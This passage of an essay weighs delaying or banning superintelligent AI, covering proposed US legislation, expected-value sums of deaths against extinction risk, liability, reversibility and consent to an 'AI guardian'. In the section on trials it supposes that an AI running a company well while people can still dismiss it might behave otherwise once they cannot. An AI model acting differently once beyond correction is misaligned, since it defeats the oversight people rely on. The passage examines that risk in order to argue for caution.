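In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The narrower ban could conflict with automated safety research, because the same agents can often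 do both.

Some company leaders also want to slow down. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined a call that September for a slower pace. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, so such calls are more useful if they lead to rules that bind every company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects rapid self-improvement by AI to go very badly, but stresses that the companies could still stop or be stopped.

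Opponents of delay reply that it kills people. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that preventing AI that would have saved lives is "a form of murder". This applies the argument from lives saved to everyone at once, and a reply to it should use numbers.

About 62 million people die each year, out of a population of roughly 8.2 billion. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about 6.2 million more deaths. If the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 82 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. The delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.08 points. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death, a reduction of about 0.76 points would be enough.

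A year's delay is easy to justify if people use it to make AI safer, but hard to justify otherwise. A 50-year ban would need to achieve much more. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction to within a percentage point, which weakens confident claims for and against delay. People can also reject superintelligence and still use medical AI. Penda's clinics in Nairobi, for example, reduced errors with a tool that reads doctors' notes, without putting it in charge.

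### No second trial, and nobody to compensate

Waymo's passengers could supply evidence about its cars because other people could learn from even a terrible crash. A handover of humanity's future might allow no second attempt, so its advocates have to rely on smaller trials, such as letting a system run a company. But a system that runs a company well while people can still dismiss it hasn't shown how it would behave when they can't. Greenblatt accepts that any test will differ massively from the real handover.

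More trials don't solve this, because they all lack the most important feature. The best substitute is to keep each step reversible for as long as possible, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, which it dropped after three months. For example, people could let AI systems propose safety research for a year while human teams kept the skills and computers to continue without them. That would be slower, and the human teams might seem wasteful until they were needed.

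Liability would do little to encourage such caution. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $50 billion by skipping a safety check, and doing so adds a 1% chance of killing everyone. The company can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so in purely financial terms the added risk has an expected cost of $10 billion, less than the extra earnings. Its directors would die too, but each of them may believe that a rival is about to take the same gamble. Strict liability and compulsory insurance could still discourage smaller accidents, some of which might be warnings of a larger one. To prevent extinction, the law has to work in advance, by refusing permission until somebody outside the company has seen convincing evidence of safety.

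### Consent on behalf of everyone

A patient can agree to a risky operation because the risk is mostly hers. No one can agree in the same way for eight billion people, many of them children, or for people who haven't been born. Requiring everyone's consent would let one person block any proposal, while requiring only a majority would let 51% risk the lives of the other 49%.

Governments already impose some risks, such as those of nuclear power, without unanimous consent. But citizens can vote out a government that builds unsafe reactors, and other countries can choose differently. An AI guardian would cover every country, and later generations might be unable to remove it, so ordinary majority support seems too little. The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for "strong public buy-in". This is a sensible minimum, but the statement doesn't specify who would measure it or whether people in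 Togo would count as much as people in California.

Refusal also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Someone dying of a disease that AI might soon cure could fairly complain that healthy voters had chosen to wait. That complaint is a good reason to use AI to work on her disease now, under supervision, but it doesn't give her, or the company that hopes to cure her, the right to accept a permanent AI guardian on everyone else's behalf.

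People consent more readily to limited powers that they can take back. A parliament could let AI systems do safety research for two years, publish which decisions the systems may make, and require a new vote to continue. Citizens who opposed the plan would still have to live with it, but they would have another chance to end it. People who accepted a permanent AI guardian would give up that chance for themselves and their grandchildren.
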